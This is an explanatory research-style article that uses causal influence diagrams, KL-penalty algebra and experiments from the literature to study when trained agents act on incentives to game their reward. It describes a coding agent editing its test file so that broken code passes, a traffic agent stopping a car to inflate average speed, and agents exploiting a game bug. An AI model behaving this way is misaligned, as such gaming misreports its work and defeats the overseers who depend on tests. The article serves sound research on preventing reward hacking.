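# When Trained AI Agents Show the Incentives That Causal Diagrams Predict

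## What an incentive diagram predicts, and for which agent

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decisions, chance events, and utility, the number the decisions should maximize. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before choosing, and all other arrows show causal influence. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they helped people make hard choices. AI safety researchers use them to draw the decision problem that a machine learning system faces and work out which parts of the world an optimal agent would gain by controlling. These sometimes include the agent's own reward signal, its users' opinions or its off switch.

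Real agents are not optimal, because they are trained with finite computing power and data and have networks of limited size. They may start to act on an incentive late, suddenly, only partly or never. Their behavior therefore differs from what the graph implies, and only experiments can show by how much.

### Policy, reward and the best possible policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action for each thing the agent might observe. In a coding agent built on a language model, the policy is the neural network, which assigns a probability to every piece of text it could write next.

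Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, some process returns a number (the reward), and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Chance affects the reward from any single attempt, so the goal is to maximize expected reward, the average over everything that could happen. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward, so several policies can be optimal at once.

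The reward an agent observes may not match what its designers wanted. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the observed reward (usually called the proxy reward) from the reward that would encourage the intended task (the true reward). In their running example, the designers want an agent to push diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The grid also has two tiles, one that sets the value of a diamond and one that sets the value of a rock, and stepping on a tile flips the value it sets. The optimal policy for the observed reward is to first make both objects worth +1 and then collect both.

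### A coding agent and its test file

A more current version of the problem needs three nodes and three arrows:

D → X → U, and D → U

D is what a coding agent does with its task. X is the test file as it stands when the grading program runs it. U is the reward, which is 1 if the test run reports a pass and 0 otherwise. An arrow runs from D to X because the agent has permission to write to the file, and another from X to U because the tests determine what counts as a pass. The direct arrow from D to U represents the honest route, in which the agent writes a better program.

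A real coding agent takes many actions per task, but this diagram has a single decision. Analysts usually handle this by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, note that an analyst can then no longer tell which action an incentive belongs to.

The property to look for is an instrumental control incentive, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define by a thought experiment. Take an optimal policy and leave everything as it is except X. Give X the value it would have had if the agent had made some other decision, d. If expected utility changes, then part of what the decision does for utility runs through X. The incentive exists if this is so for every optimal policy:

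E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U(X_d) is the utility after the swap, and both averages are conditional on what the agent observed. Everitt and colleagues also describe the same idea by splitting the decision into two copies, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

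Suppose the coding agent can either work on the program, which then passes the original tests 60% of the time, or rewrite the test file so that anything passes and leave the program broken. Editing the test file scores 1 on average and working on the program scores 0.6, so the only optimal policy is to edit. If the original test file were then restored and everything else stayed the same, the broken program would fail and score 0 instead of 1, so the incentive exists.

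The definition of an instrumental control incentive took a few years to settle. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used an "intervention incentive", which exists whenever an agent would do better if it were given control of X. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this includes things the agent cannot affect. A chess program, for example, would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. The newer definition requires that the agent's own decision can affect X. The fullest version is in Carey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, which extends the definition from single variables to sets of them. The thesis also adds a broader concept, the "impact incentive", which covers an agent's influence on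 a variable whether that influence helps to earn utility or is a side effect. A coding agent that predictably fills up a log folder as it works has no instrumental control incentive on the folder if nothing in it feeds into the reward.

### The path criterion

Checking the definition directly requires numbers that designers often don't have, but they can use a theorem instead. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node. The coding diagram has such a path, D → X → U.

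One half of the proof is almost immediate. If no arrows lead from D to X, changing the decision cannot change X, and if none lead from X to U, changing X cannot change the utility. The swap has no effect in either case.

For the other half, Carey constructs an example. The decision is 0 or 1, every node along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the later nodes on the path copy that 0 and utility is 0. The two averages differ, so the incentive exists.

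A path guarantees only that the graph "admits" the incentive, meaning that at least one set of numbers compatible with the graph produces it. The proof uses one such set, chosen for convenience, and the numbers that describe an actual coding agent may be quite different. Every row in the table below fits the same three-arrow graph. The payoff gap is the extra proxy reward that the agent earns by editing instead of doing honest work.

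| Honest work passes | What happens to an edited test file | Optimal policy | Incentive on X? | Payoff gap for editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Anything passes | Edit | Yes | +0.4 |
| 99.9% | Anything passes | Edit | Yes | +0.001 |
| 100% | Anything passes | Either | No | 0 |
| 60% | Grader spots the change and scores 0 | Leave the file alone | Yes | −0.6 |
| 60% | Grader restores the original first | Leave the file alone | No | −0.6 |

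When honest work always passes, the two policies tie, so both are optimal. An incentive must hold under every optimal policy, and swapping in the edited file changes nothing for an agent that works honestly, so there is no incentive. When the grader restores the original file, the diagram still has an arrow from D to X, but the agent's edits never reach the version used for grading.

In the row with the vigilant grader, the agent has an incentive to control the test file, but the optimal policy leaves the file alone. This is possible because an instrumental control incentive means that utility depends on how the decision affects X, and the most valuable effect can be to keep X as it is. Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in one of their reward-tampering designs, where the only instrumental goal the agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. An incentive to control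 the test file therefore does not imply that the agent will edit it, even if the agent is a perfect optimizer.

The diagram also doesn't show how large an incentive is. The verdict is the same for honest pass rates of 60% and 99.9%, though the gain from editing is 400 times larger at the lower rate. The inequality in the definition doesn't measure this gain either. In both cases it compares 1 with 0, because the swap leaves a broken program to be run against real tests, while the gain is the difference in payoff between editing and the best honest alternative. Everitt and colleagues say in the 2021 paper that their results will not help with the relative strength of different incentives.

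An incentive diagram is even less able to predict when a behavior will appear in training, because it has no node for the learning algorithm, the initial policy or the number of attempts so far. Two agents could face the same diagram with the same numbers even if one started with a policy that edits test files in 1% of attempts and the other with a policy that has never edited them. The path criterion would give the same result for both.

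The criterion can only rule incentives out. Everitt and colleagues state in the reward-tampering paper that a diagram can support a claim that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present. If the tests are stored on a machine the agent cannot write to, the arrow from D to X disappears, and so does the incentive, for every possible set of numbers and for agents of any ability. Carey reports that nobody has established how often a path comes with a real incentive, but suggests that a proof might follow the lines of an older result, that variables which a causal graph allows to be dependent almost always are. Even such a proof would only show that the effect is rarely exactly zero, and the effect could still be too small for any learner to detect.

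Ruling out an incentive also depends on having drawn the right graph, and records of an agent's behaviour may not show which graph is right. Carey gives a pair of three-node diagrams in which a middle variable W copies the decision D. Utility is W + D in the first diagram and 2 × D in the second, which has no arrow from W. Any given policy produces the same data in both, yet only the first has a path from the decision to utility through W. To tell them apart, someone has to know how the grader works, or change W independently and see whether utility changes. Designers also miss arrows. Everitt and colleagues mention in the 2019 paper that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game makes the game run arbitrary code, which is in principle a route to the score that no one would have thought to draw.

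### Where optimality comes in

The path criterion does not mention optimal policies, but the incentive it detects is a property of optimal policies only. In the earlier case where honest work passes 99.9% of the time, a policy that never touches the test file earns 0.999 out of a possible 1. Most engineers would call that agent trained. But its policy is not optimal, so under the definition, whether an incentive exists depends only on the optimal policy, which earns 0.001 more.

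The researchers who built the framework acknowledge that its predictions depend on the agent. In their 2020 paper, Carey and colleagues write that incentive analysis lets one "(imperfectly)" predict an agent's behaviour without knowing how it works inside, assuming the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. They do not say how smart that is. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues write that the instrumental goals in their diagrams matter mainly for systems capable enough to make use of them, and they decline to guess whether that takes advanced causal reasoning or something much simpler. In a footnote to their post for the working group, Everitt and colleagues list computational constraints, the choice of learning algorithm, and the interface between agent and environment as other forces that shape behaviour alongside incentives. The coding diagram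 omits all three, which vary from one training run to the next.

### Present, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for describing how a trained agent can differ from an optimal one. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. The paper's main example is a content recommendation system that scores well when it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its score by getting better at predicting or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

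An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. In the recommender, the incentive to drive users away is present if some types of user are easier to predict than others.

An incentive for a behaviour is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform that behaviour more often than chance. If a learning algorithm never observes how today's recommendations change tomorrow's audience, the incentive to change the audience may stay hidden. It may be revealed if an outer loop trains many copies of the algorithm in parallel and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, because the outer loop selects on results that include the changed audience. Krueger and colleagues tested this experimentally.

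An incentive is *pursued* if the trained system does what the incentive favors. A revealed incentive can go unpursued because the network is too small, because there is too little data, or by chance. In the recommender, it may be too hard to learn which items drive people away, or the system may learn an easier way to raise its score instead.

The same distinction applies to the coding agent. If honest work passes 60% of the time and an edited file always passes, there is an incentive to edit the file. When the edit raises the score within the same task, ordinary reinforcement learning can reveal this incentive to the agent, but whether a particular agent pursues it has to be observed. When the edit raises the score only on the next task, because the file carries over, an algorithm that credits each action with only the current task's score might hide the incentive. This is not guaranteed,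 since Krueger and colleagues found that some learners meant to optimize only present reward still act on incentives for later reward.

These terms apply to behaviours, whereas the path criterion applies to variables. With the vigilant grader, there is an instrumental control incentive on the test file but no incentive to *edit* it. It is also hard to tell from outside whether an incentive is hidden or revealed. If a trained agent leaves the test file alone, an incentive to edit it may be hidden from the learning algorithm, or it may be revealed and the agent may just need more training. Krueger and colleagues concede this difficulty, so they built environments simple enough that any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour.

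### Measures of optimization pressure

To test whether an incentive appears as agents get closer to optimal, an experimenter has to vary optimization pressure, which is how strongly the policy is pushed towards high reward. No single parameter controls this pressure.

The most obvious measure of optimization pressure is the number of training steps, meaning updates to the policy. Another is model size, the number of adjustable values in the network, which limits how complicated a policy it can represent. A third is the strength of a penalty in the training objective, either for low entropy (concentrating probability on a few actions) or for moving away from the base policy, the one that existed before the training under study began. Weakening either penalty lets the policy pursue reward further. The last common measure, which requires no training, is the number of outputs drawn from a fixed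 policy when only the highest-scoring one is kept. Drawing more outputs increases the pressure.

The charge for moving away from the base policy usually takes the form of a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which also serves as a measure in its own right. Take the outputs that the trained policy produces. For each one, work out how many times likelier the trained policy makes it than the base policy did, take the logarithm, and average:

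KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π is the trained policy, π₀ is the base policy, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If the base policy edits the test file in 1% of attempts, the result for a policy that always edits it is at least ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the base policy edits it once in a million attempts, the minimum is about 13.8 nats.

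Model size, training steps and KL divergence can disagree because they measure different things. Model size determines which policies are available, but not how far training went. Ten thousand steps under a heavy KL penalty may leave a policy closer to its base than a few hundred steps without one. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its base, but not in which direction, so an agent's policy can move 4.6 nats because the agent adopts a new style of code comment, even if it never opens the test file.

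Selection and training can give different results even for the behaviour at issue. Suppose the base policy edits 1% of the time, honest work passes 60% of the time, and selection picks at random among the outputs that pass. Most of those outputs are honest because honest attempts are much more common. The share of edits among the selected outputs never exceeds about 1.7%, however many outputs there are to choose from. Training all the way to the optimal policy would raise it to 100%.

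## How an incentive turns into behaviour: a worked calculation

In 2019 Everitt and colleagues justified studying optimal agents by calling rational behaviour a "limit point of increasing intelligence". Trained agents stop short of that limit, and how often they act on an incentive depends mainly on the reward for each option and how often the base policy already takes it. Given those numbers, we can calculate a rate of cheating in a few lines of algebra.

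Suppose all tasks are alike and the coding agent has only two options. It can work honestly, which passes 80% of the time, or cheat by editing the test file, which passes 90% of the time (some edits go wrong). Honest work then earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 0.9, so the payoff gap is 0.1 and the optimal policy is to cheat every time. The base policy cheats once in 1,000 attempts.

### How close to optimal an honest agent can be

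Let p be the probability that the agent cheats. Its expected reward is 0.8 + 0.1p and the best possible is 0.9, so it falls short by 0.1 × (1 − p). If the shortfall is at most ε, then:

p ≥ 1 − ε / gap

An agent within 0.05 of the optimum must cheat at least half the time, and an agent within 0.01 must cheat at least 90% of the time. An agent that falls short of the optimum by 0.1 or more need not cheat at all.

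The bound also holds when there are more than two options. The gap compares cheating with the best alternative, so every attempt without cheating scores at least 0.1 below cheating, and often more. Weak programmers therefore have to cheat more often than strong ones to reach the same score. If an agent's honest attempts average 0.6, each one falls 0.3 short, and the agent has to cheat at least 83% of the time to get within 0.05 of the optimum.

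"Nearly optimal" therefore means little until we compare the shortfall with the gap. In the earlier case, where honest work passed 99.9% of the time, the gap was only 0.001.

Causal models can accommodate nearly optimal agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which extends influence diagrams to several agents, replaces the assumption of optimality with a "rationality relation" that specifies which policies an agent might adopt in given circumstances. One version allows any policy that the agent could improve on by no more than ε. For the coding agent, ε = 0.05 allows any cheating rate from 50% to 100%, and ε = 0.1 allows any rate at all. Narrowing the range requires some account of how the agent arrived at its policy.

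### Cheating under a KL penalty

One such account starts from the KL penalty, the charge for moving away from the base policy. Training then maximizes expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where β is the penalty weight. With two options, setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives:

gap − β × [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))] = 0

Here p₀ is the base policy's rate of cheating. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of cheating, and its logarithm is the log-odds. Rearranging:

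odds of cheating = base odds × exp(gap / β)

The base odds of cheating are 1 to 999. The probability of cheating is one half when the odds are even, so exp(0.1 / β) must equal 999, which gives β = 0.1 / ln 999, or about 0.0145.

At this weight, the best policy is to cheat exactly half the time, even though cheating always brings more reward. Moving from the base policy to constant cheating gains about 0.1 in reward and incurs a penalty of about 0.1, so the net gain is about zero. Cheating half the time gains 0.05 and incurs a penalty of only 0.04. The first few steps away from the base policy add little penalty for the reward they bring, and the last few add much more.

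The cheating rate rises steeply as the penalty weight falls. It is 0.3% at a weight of 0.1 and 10% at about 0.021. Roughly halving the weight again, to 0.011, raises the rate to 90%. An engineer who tested only weights of 0.05 and above would see cheating in no more than 1% of attempts.

The same rule covers any number of outputs. It multiplies each output's base probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results to sum to one. An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof of the general rule. Outputs with equal rewards keep their original proportions.

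Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, derives the same formula as a model of bounded rationality. Hyland's agents have habits, and departing from them takes mental effort, measured as a KL divergence. In games where everyone moves once, the result is a version of quantal response, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes quantal response as a model in which players choose noisily and a parameter sets how sensitive they are to payoffs. Hyland proves that behaviour approaches that of fully rational players as the effort of departing from habit goes to zero, provided that the habitual policy gives every action some probability.

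Hyland also simulated a single agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm gives a reward of +1 and the other −4, and the agent can give up some reward to see a cue that reveals which is which. Average reward approached the optimum smoothly as the penalty for departing from habit shrank. But the habitual policy was uniform, so the agent already tried every action often. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar choice for small, finite decision problems. In one of their two methods, each action's probability is proportional to exp(value / α), and they raise optimization pressure by lowering α. Under that rule, the coding agent would cheat half the time before any pressure and 73% of the time at α = 0.1. A model with a uniform starting point cannot show the long delay that comes from starting with a 1 in 1,000 chance of cheating.

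The direction of the penalty matters too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes the solution for the reversed penalty, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over the base policy's outputs. With the coding agent's numbers, cheating reaches one half at a weight of about 0.050. If the base policy instead cheats once in a million attempts, that weight is still about 0.050, whereas under the usual penalty it falls from 0.0145 to 0.0072. The reversed penalty is high when a policy abandons what the base policy did often, but it adds almost nothing when the policy takes up behaviour that the base policy rarely showed. Rarity in the base policy is therefore much less of a safeguard under the reversed penalty.

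### The learning curve

The penalized optimum is where training would end up, and says nothing about the path. For the path, suppose that each training step solves a small KL-penalized problem of its own, with a weight of 1 and the previous step's policy as the base. By the formula above, each step multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(0.1), so the log-odds rise by exactly the payoff gap:

log-odds after t steps = starting log-odds + gap × t

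This is an idealized form of the natural policy gradient, a method that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. In the limit of small steps it becomes the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its current share and to its advantage over the average:

dp/dt = p × (reward for cheating − average reward) = gap × p × (1 − p)

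After t steps, the policy is the same as the KL-penalized optimum with a weight of 1/t, so one table can show both.

| Step | Equivalent penalty weight | Cheating, starting at 1 in 1,000 | Average reward, starting at 1 in 1,000 | Cheating, starting at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.1% | 0.800 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.27% | 0.800 | 0.0003% |
| 25 | 0.040 | 1.2% | 0.801 | 0.0012% |
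| 50 | 0.020 | 13% | 0.813 | 0.015% |
| 69 | 0.0145 | 50% | 0.850 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 96% | 0.896 | 2.2% |
| 138 | 0.0072 | 99.9% | 0.900 | 50% |

Cheating barely rises during the first 25 steps, then goes from 10% to 90% between steps 47 and 91. The log-odds of cheating increase by the same 0.1 at every step from the beginning, even though the change looks sudden on a graph. A sharp rise in cheating therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent has discovered something new or crossed a threshold of ability.

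The midpoint comes at step ln((1 − p₀) / p₀) / gap. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer in the base policy only doubles the time to the midpoint, from 69 steps to 138, and the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 44 steps. Halving the gap doubles both times. If the base policy never cheats, training never reaches the midpoint, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

A "step" here is a unit of the model, and a smaller step size would stretch the whole curve over more steps. The curve's shape, but not its step numbers, is therefore worth comparing with the onset of cheating measured in language models.

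Ordinary gradient ascent behaves very differently from the idealized curve. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score, or logit, for each option and turns the scores into probabilities in the standard way. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that each score then changes at a rate equal to the option's current probability times its advantage over the average, so a rare option's score changes slowly because the option is rare. For the coding agent, the log-odds initially rise by only 0.0002 per step, 500 times more slowly than before. Integrating the equation with the same step size puts the midpoint at about step 5,060, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 133 steps. If the starting probability is one in a million, the midpoint comes after about 5 million steps. Reducing the base rate a thousandfold therefore makes the delay about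 a thousand times as long, whereas on the idealized curve it only doubled the delay.

It is not settled which curve is closer to how language models are trained. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores several attempts at a task against one another, reduces to a replicator-type drift when rewards contain no errors. But *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes the replicator equation as a simplification chosen because it is easy to solve, not as what standard policy-gradient updates literally do. Both curves are S-shaped, so the shape is much more trustworthy than the dates they give.

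### Rare behaviour has to turn up first

Both curves assume that the algorithm knows the average reward of each option. A real algorithm learns from a batch of attempts, and most batches contain no cheating at all. The chance that n attempts include at least one example is:

1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a batch contains at least one example of cheating is 1.6% for a batch of 16 and 6.2% for a batch of 64. If the rate stayed at its starting value, a run with batches of 16 would have about a one in three chance of reaching step 69 without a single example. At a base rate of one in a million, the chance of seeing any example in 138 batches of 16 would be about 0.2%. The idealized curve has the agent cheating 50% of the time by then, based on examples it would almost certainly never have seen.

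A single example does not show the payoff gap either, because an edited test file that passes earns the same reward of 1 as an honest program that passes. The run needs about 36 edits, or some 36,000 attempts at the base rate, before the edits' average score is two standard errors above 0.8. Learning algorithms update on whatever rewards they get, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Luck in the early batches can therefore push the rate of cheating up or down, and cheating may start at quite different times in two runs with identical settings.

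### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's largest omission is probably function approximation. It gives each behaviour its own adjustable number, but a neural network uses the same parameters for everything. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that when the parameters have moved only a little, the change in an output's log-probability is roughly the inner product of the parameter change and the gradient of that log-probability. The error grows at most with the square of the distance moved. Training on honest attempts alone can therefore make cheating more or less likely. If the rewarded honest work involves a lot of confident rewriting of files, the agent could start editing tests more often before it has ever been rewarded for doing so.

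A network may also be unable to represent the penalized optimum. With pass-or-fail rewards and a weak penalty, that optimum is spread over all the passing outputs in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a language model can far more easily put nearly all its probability on a few passing outputs, and tends to collapse onto them as the penalty shrinks. For the coding agent, those few outputs might be honest programs or edited tests, and the formula for the odds would not predict which.

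The alternatives also change during training. Suppose honest work improves steadily from 0.8 to 0.9 over the first 100 steps. The gap shrinks to zero as it does, so the log-odds rise by 5 in total instead of 10, and cheating peaks at 13%. If honest work keeps improving after that, cheating declines. If an agent learns to program quickly enough, its incentive to cheat can disappear before cheating becomes its main strategy, though the gap will remain on tasks that stay too hard for it.

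The gap can also vary between tasks. Suppose cheating gains 0.3 on half the tasks and loses 0.1 on the other half, so the average gap is still 0.1. If the agent can't tell the two kinds apart, its cheating rate follows the original curve. If it can, the rate reaches 50% on the first kind at about step 23 and falls towards zero on the second, so the overall rate levels off at 50%. Someone who knew only the average gap would expect cheating to take three times as long to develop and to spread eventually to every task.

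### Imperfect agents in causal models

There is still little formal work on the incentives of imperfect agents. Hyland describes incentive design for such agents as largely unexplored. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines an agent relative to a chosen rationality relation, of which optimality is only one, but it works mainly with optimal responses and leaves a detailed study of the alternatives to later research. Carey points out a further obstacle to measuring how strong an incentive is, and not just whether it is present. The definition of an instrumental control incentive compares outcomes from two versions of events that cannot both happen, so estimating the incentive's strength from data would take extra assumptions or a more testable definition.

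Work on measuring goal-directedness has made more progress with imperfect agents. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random. So that suboptimal agents can also count as goal-directed, they find the most random policy that attains each possible level of expected utility, then base the score on whichever of these policies predicts the agent best. In their example, a mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and a mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

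The measure gives the coding agent's base policy, which works honestly 99.9% of the time, a score of 0.685 for pursuit of the proxy reward. That is almost as high as the 0.693 for constant cheating, while the score at the midpoint of training is zero. The base policy scores so high because it picks the lower-reward option very consistently, and the measure does not distinguish minimizing a utility function from maximizing it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. The coding agent's score would then rise from −0.685 to 0.693 as training proceeds.

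Even with the fix, the measure describes the agent's policy, not the incentive behind it. MacDermott and colleagues wanted the score to stay the same when the utility function is rescaled, and they proved that it does. An agent that always cheats therefore scores 0.693 whether cheating gains it 0.1 or 0.001.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such measures confuse pursuing a goal with being able to reach it. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective property of the system. This matters for the coding agent because an agent that doesn't know how to edit the test file and one that knows how but refrains have the same policy, and so the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a possible remedy from separate work by Everitt and colleagues, which is to estimate the agent's abilities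 first and then compare its behaviour with the best that an agent with those abilities could do. Here that would mean explicitly asking the agent to edit a test file and counting how often it succeeds, before concluding anything from the fact that it doesn't edit one unasked.

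## Sudden reward hacking in simulated control tasks

In the worked calculation, cheating spread along a smooth curve because the agent had two options and the algorithm always had access to the reward for each. With neural networks in more complex simulators, cheating can spread less smoothly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulators and gradually increased the agents' capability. In several cases, the true reward dropped sharply past a certain level of capability. They called these drops phase transitions, and their paper is the main early source for the claim that reward hacking can begin abruptly.

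### Four simulators and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic simulator, a network sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars that share the road with simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulator, a network tightens, loosens or keeps the social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The other two tasks are dosing insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes and flying the plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulator, Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward and one or more proxies that a designer could plausibly have used instead.

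| Simulator | Proxy reward | What is wrong with it | True reward fell? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Quantity measured | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed near the merge only | Area measured | Yes | Yes |
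| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | Quantity measured | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Quantity measured | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Quantity measured | Yes | No |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the drop was a phase transition. Proxies with wrong weights did the least damage. True reward fell for one of those four, compared with four of the other five.

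Pan and colleagues varied capability in four ways. One was model size, which produced the phase transitions in the table. In separate tests, they trained Riverraid agents for longer, let the traffic policy choose its accelerations in finer steps, and gave the COVID policy better information by randomly testing more of the population.

In Riverraid, longer training raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward when the proxy underweighted smooth movement, even though the table lists that proxy as harmless. Finer control and better information also tended to lower the true reward, but they left the proxy reward roughly unchanged. This is hard to explain by incentives, because an agent that abandons the intended behaviour for something more rewarding should get a higher proxy reward. A flat proxy reward suggests that several policies scored about equally well on the proxy, and that the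 more capable agents ended up with policies that earned less true reward.

### The car on the ramp

The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp. The designers want short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. A small network merges its car into the traffic, and the cars already on the highway slow down to make room. A large network stops its car on the ramp and leaves it there. The highway traffic then flows freely, so the average speed rises even though one car is stopped. Average commute time gets much worse, because the stopped car never arrives.

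An example with invented numbers shows when stopping the ramp car gives a higher average speed than letting it merge. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 30 metres per second if the ramp car stops, and all 21 cars travel at 28 if it merges. Stopping it gives an average of 600 / 21, or about 28.6, which is 2% higher than merging. With fewer than 14 cars on the highway, merging would give the higher average. The gain in average speed from stopping the car can therefore be small, and it depends on how busy the road is, while the loss of true reward is very large.

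A causal influence diagram of this task has a path from the policy through the speed of the highway traffic to the proxy reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on that speed, regardless of network size. Pan and colleagues found that only the larger networks acted on this incentive by stopping the car.

It isn't obvious why size should matter here, since even a tiny network can represent "brake". Braking on the ramp while driving normally everywhere else may be harder to represent. Or the larger networks may have got closer to the optimum in the training they had. Under the second explanation, but not the first, a small network would also stop its car if it trained for long enough.

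The COVID policies also changed, though less starkly. When the proxy ignores political cost, the larger policy imposes restrictions much sooner than the smaller one. This keeps intensive care units fairly empty and avoids the need for stricter rules later, so the proxy reward is high. But the public must live under tight rules while it sees few signs of an epidemic.

### Flawed proxies that did little harm

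In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues tried a "pacifist" proxy reward for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score, which players normally raise by shooting things. Although the two rewards conflicted over shooting, true reward did not fall as the networks grew. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points.

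A few pacifist agents exploited a simulator bug that can hold the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues, so they survived without firing. Most people would call that reward hacking, and it occurred under a proxy marked "No" in the table. The table records whether true reward fell as capability grew, so an exploit that only some agents find may not show up in it.

Proxies with the wrong weights should cause less trouble for a more general reason. A proxy that includes everything the designers care about, but weights it slightly wrong, may still have the same best policy as the true reward, depending on the shape of the set of available policies.

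### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why true reward can rise at first and then fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies define a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of state and action. In a finite problem, the points for all policies fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, one that never randomizes.

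A policy's expected reward is the sum of its state-action frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Every reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies, and the optimal policy is the point of the polytope furthest in that direction. The directions of the proxy and the true reward are separated by an angle.

Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. At first it can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path hits a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face. The path keeps hitting faces and turning until it reaches the proxy's optimum, and after each turn the true reward may rise or fall.

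In a version of the coding agent example that is simple enough to draw, the agent can also submit nothing, which earns zero. Honest work still earns a proxy reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 0.9, but only honest work earns true reward, also 0.8. A policy is now three probabilities that add up to one, so the polytope is a triangle.

The agent starts out working honestly, cheating, and submitting nothing one third of the time each. The steepest path first makes both honest work and cheating more common at the expense of submitting nothing, and true reward rises from 0.27 to 0.38. The path then reaches an edge of the triangle, where the agent always submits something, working honestly 47% of the time and cheating 53% of the time. From there, the only way to gain proxy reward is to replace honest work with cheating, so true reward falls to zero. Cheating increases on both stretches of the path,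 but on the first it mostly replaces submitting nothing, which earns no true reward.

The angle between the two rewards in this example is about 66 degrees. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely, so wrong weights are often harmless. If they tilt the proxy only slightly, the path may well end at the same corner.

### How often true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues checked how common this pattern is in small artificial environments, including grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, used one from each pair as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by blending it with the other.

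To vary optimization pressure, the researchers either used the exp(value / α) rule from the earlier calculation or added α times the policy's entropy to the reward. They defined optimization pressure as λ = e^(−α), which runs from 0 for a random policy to 1 for an optimal one.

The experiment produced 30,400 data points, and in 19.3% of them true reward was lower at full pressure than at some earlier stage. The drop tended to be larger for proxies at a wider angle to the true reward, with a correlation of 0.29. Agents that discounted future reward more heavily showed smaller drops, but that correlation was only 0.07. The number of states made no measurable difference.

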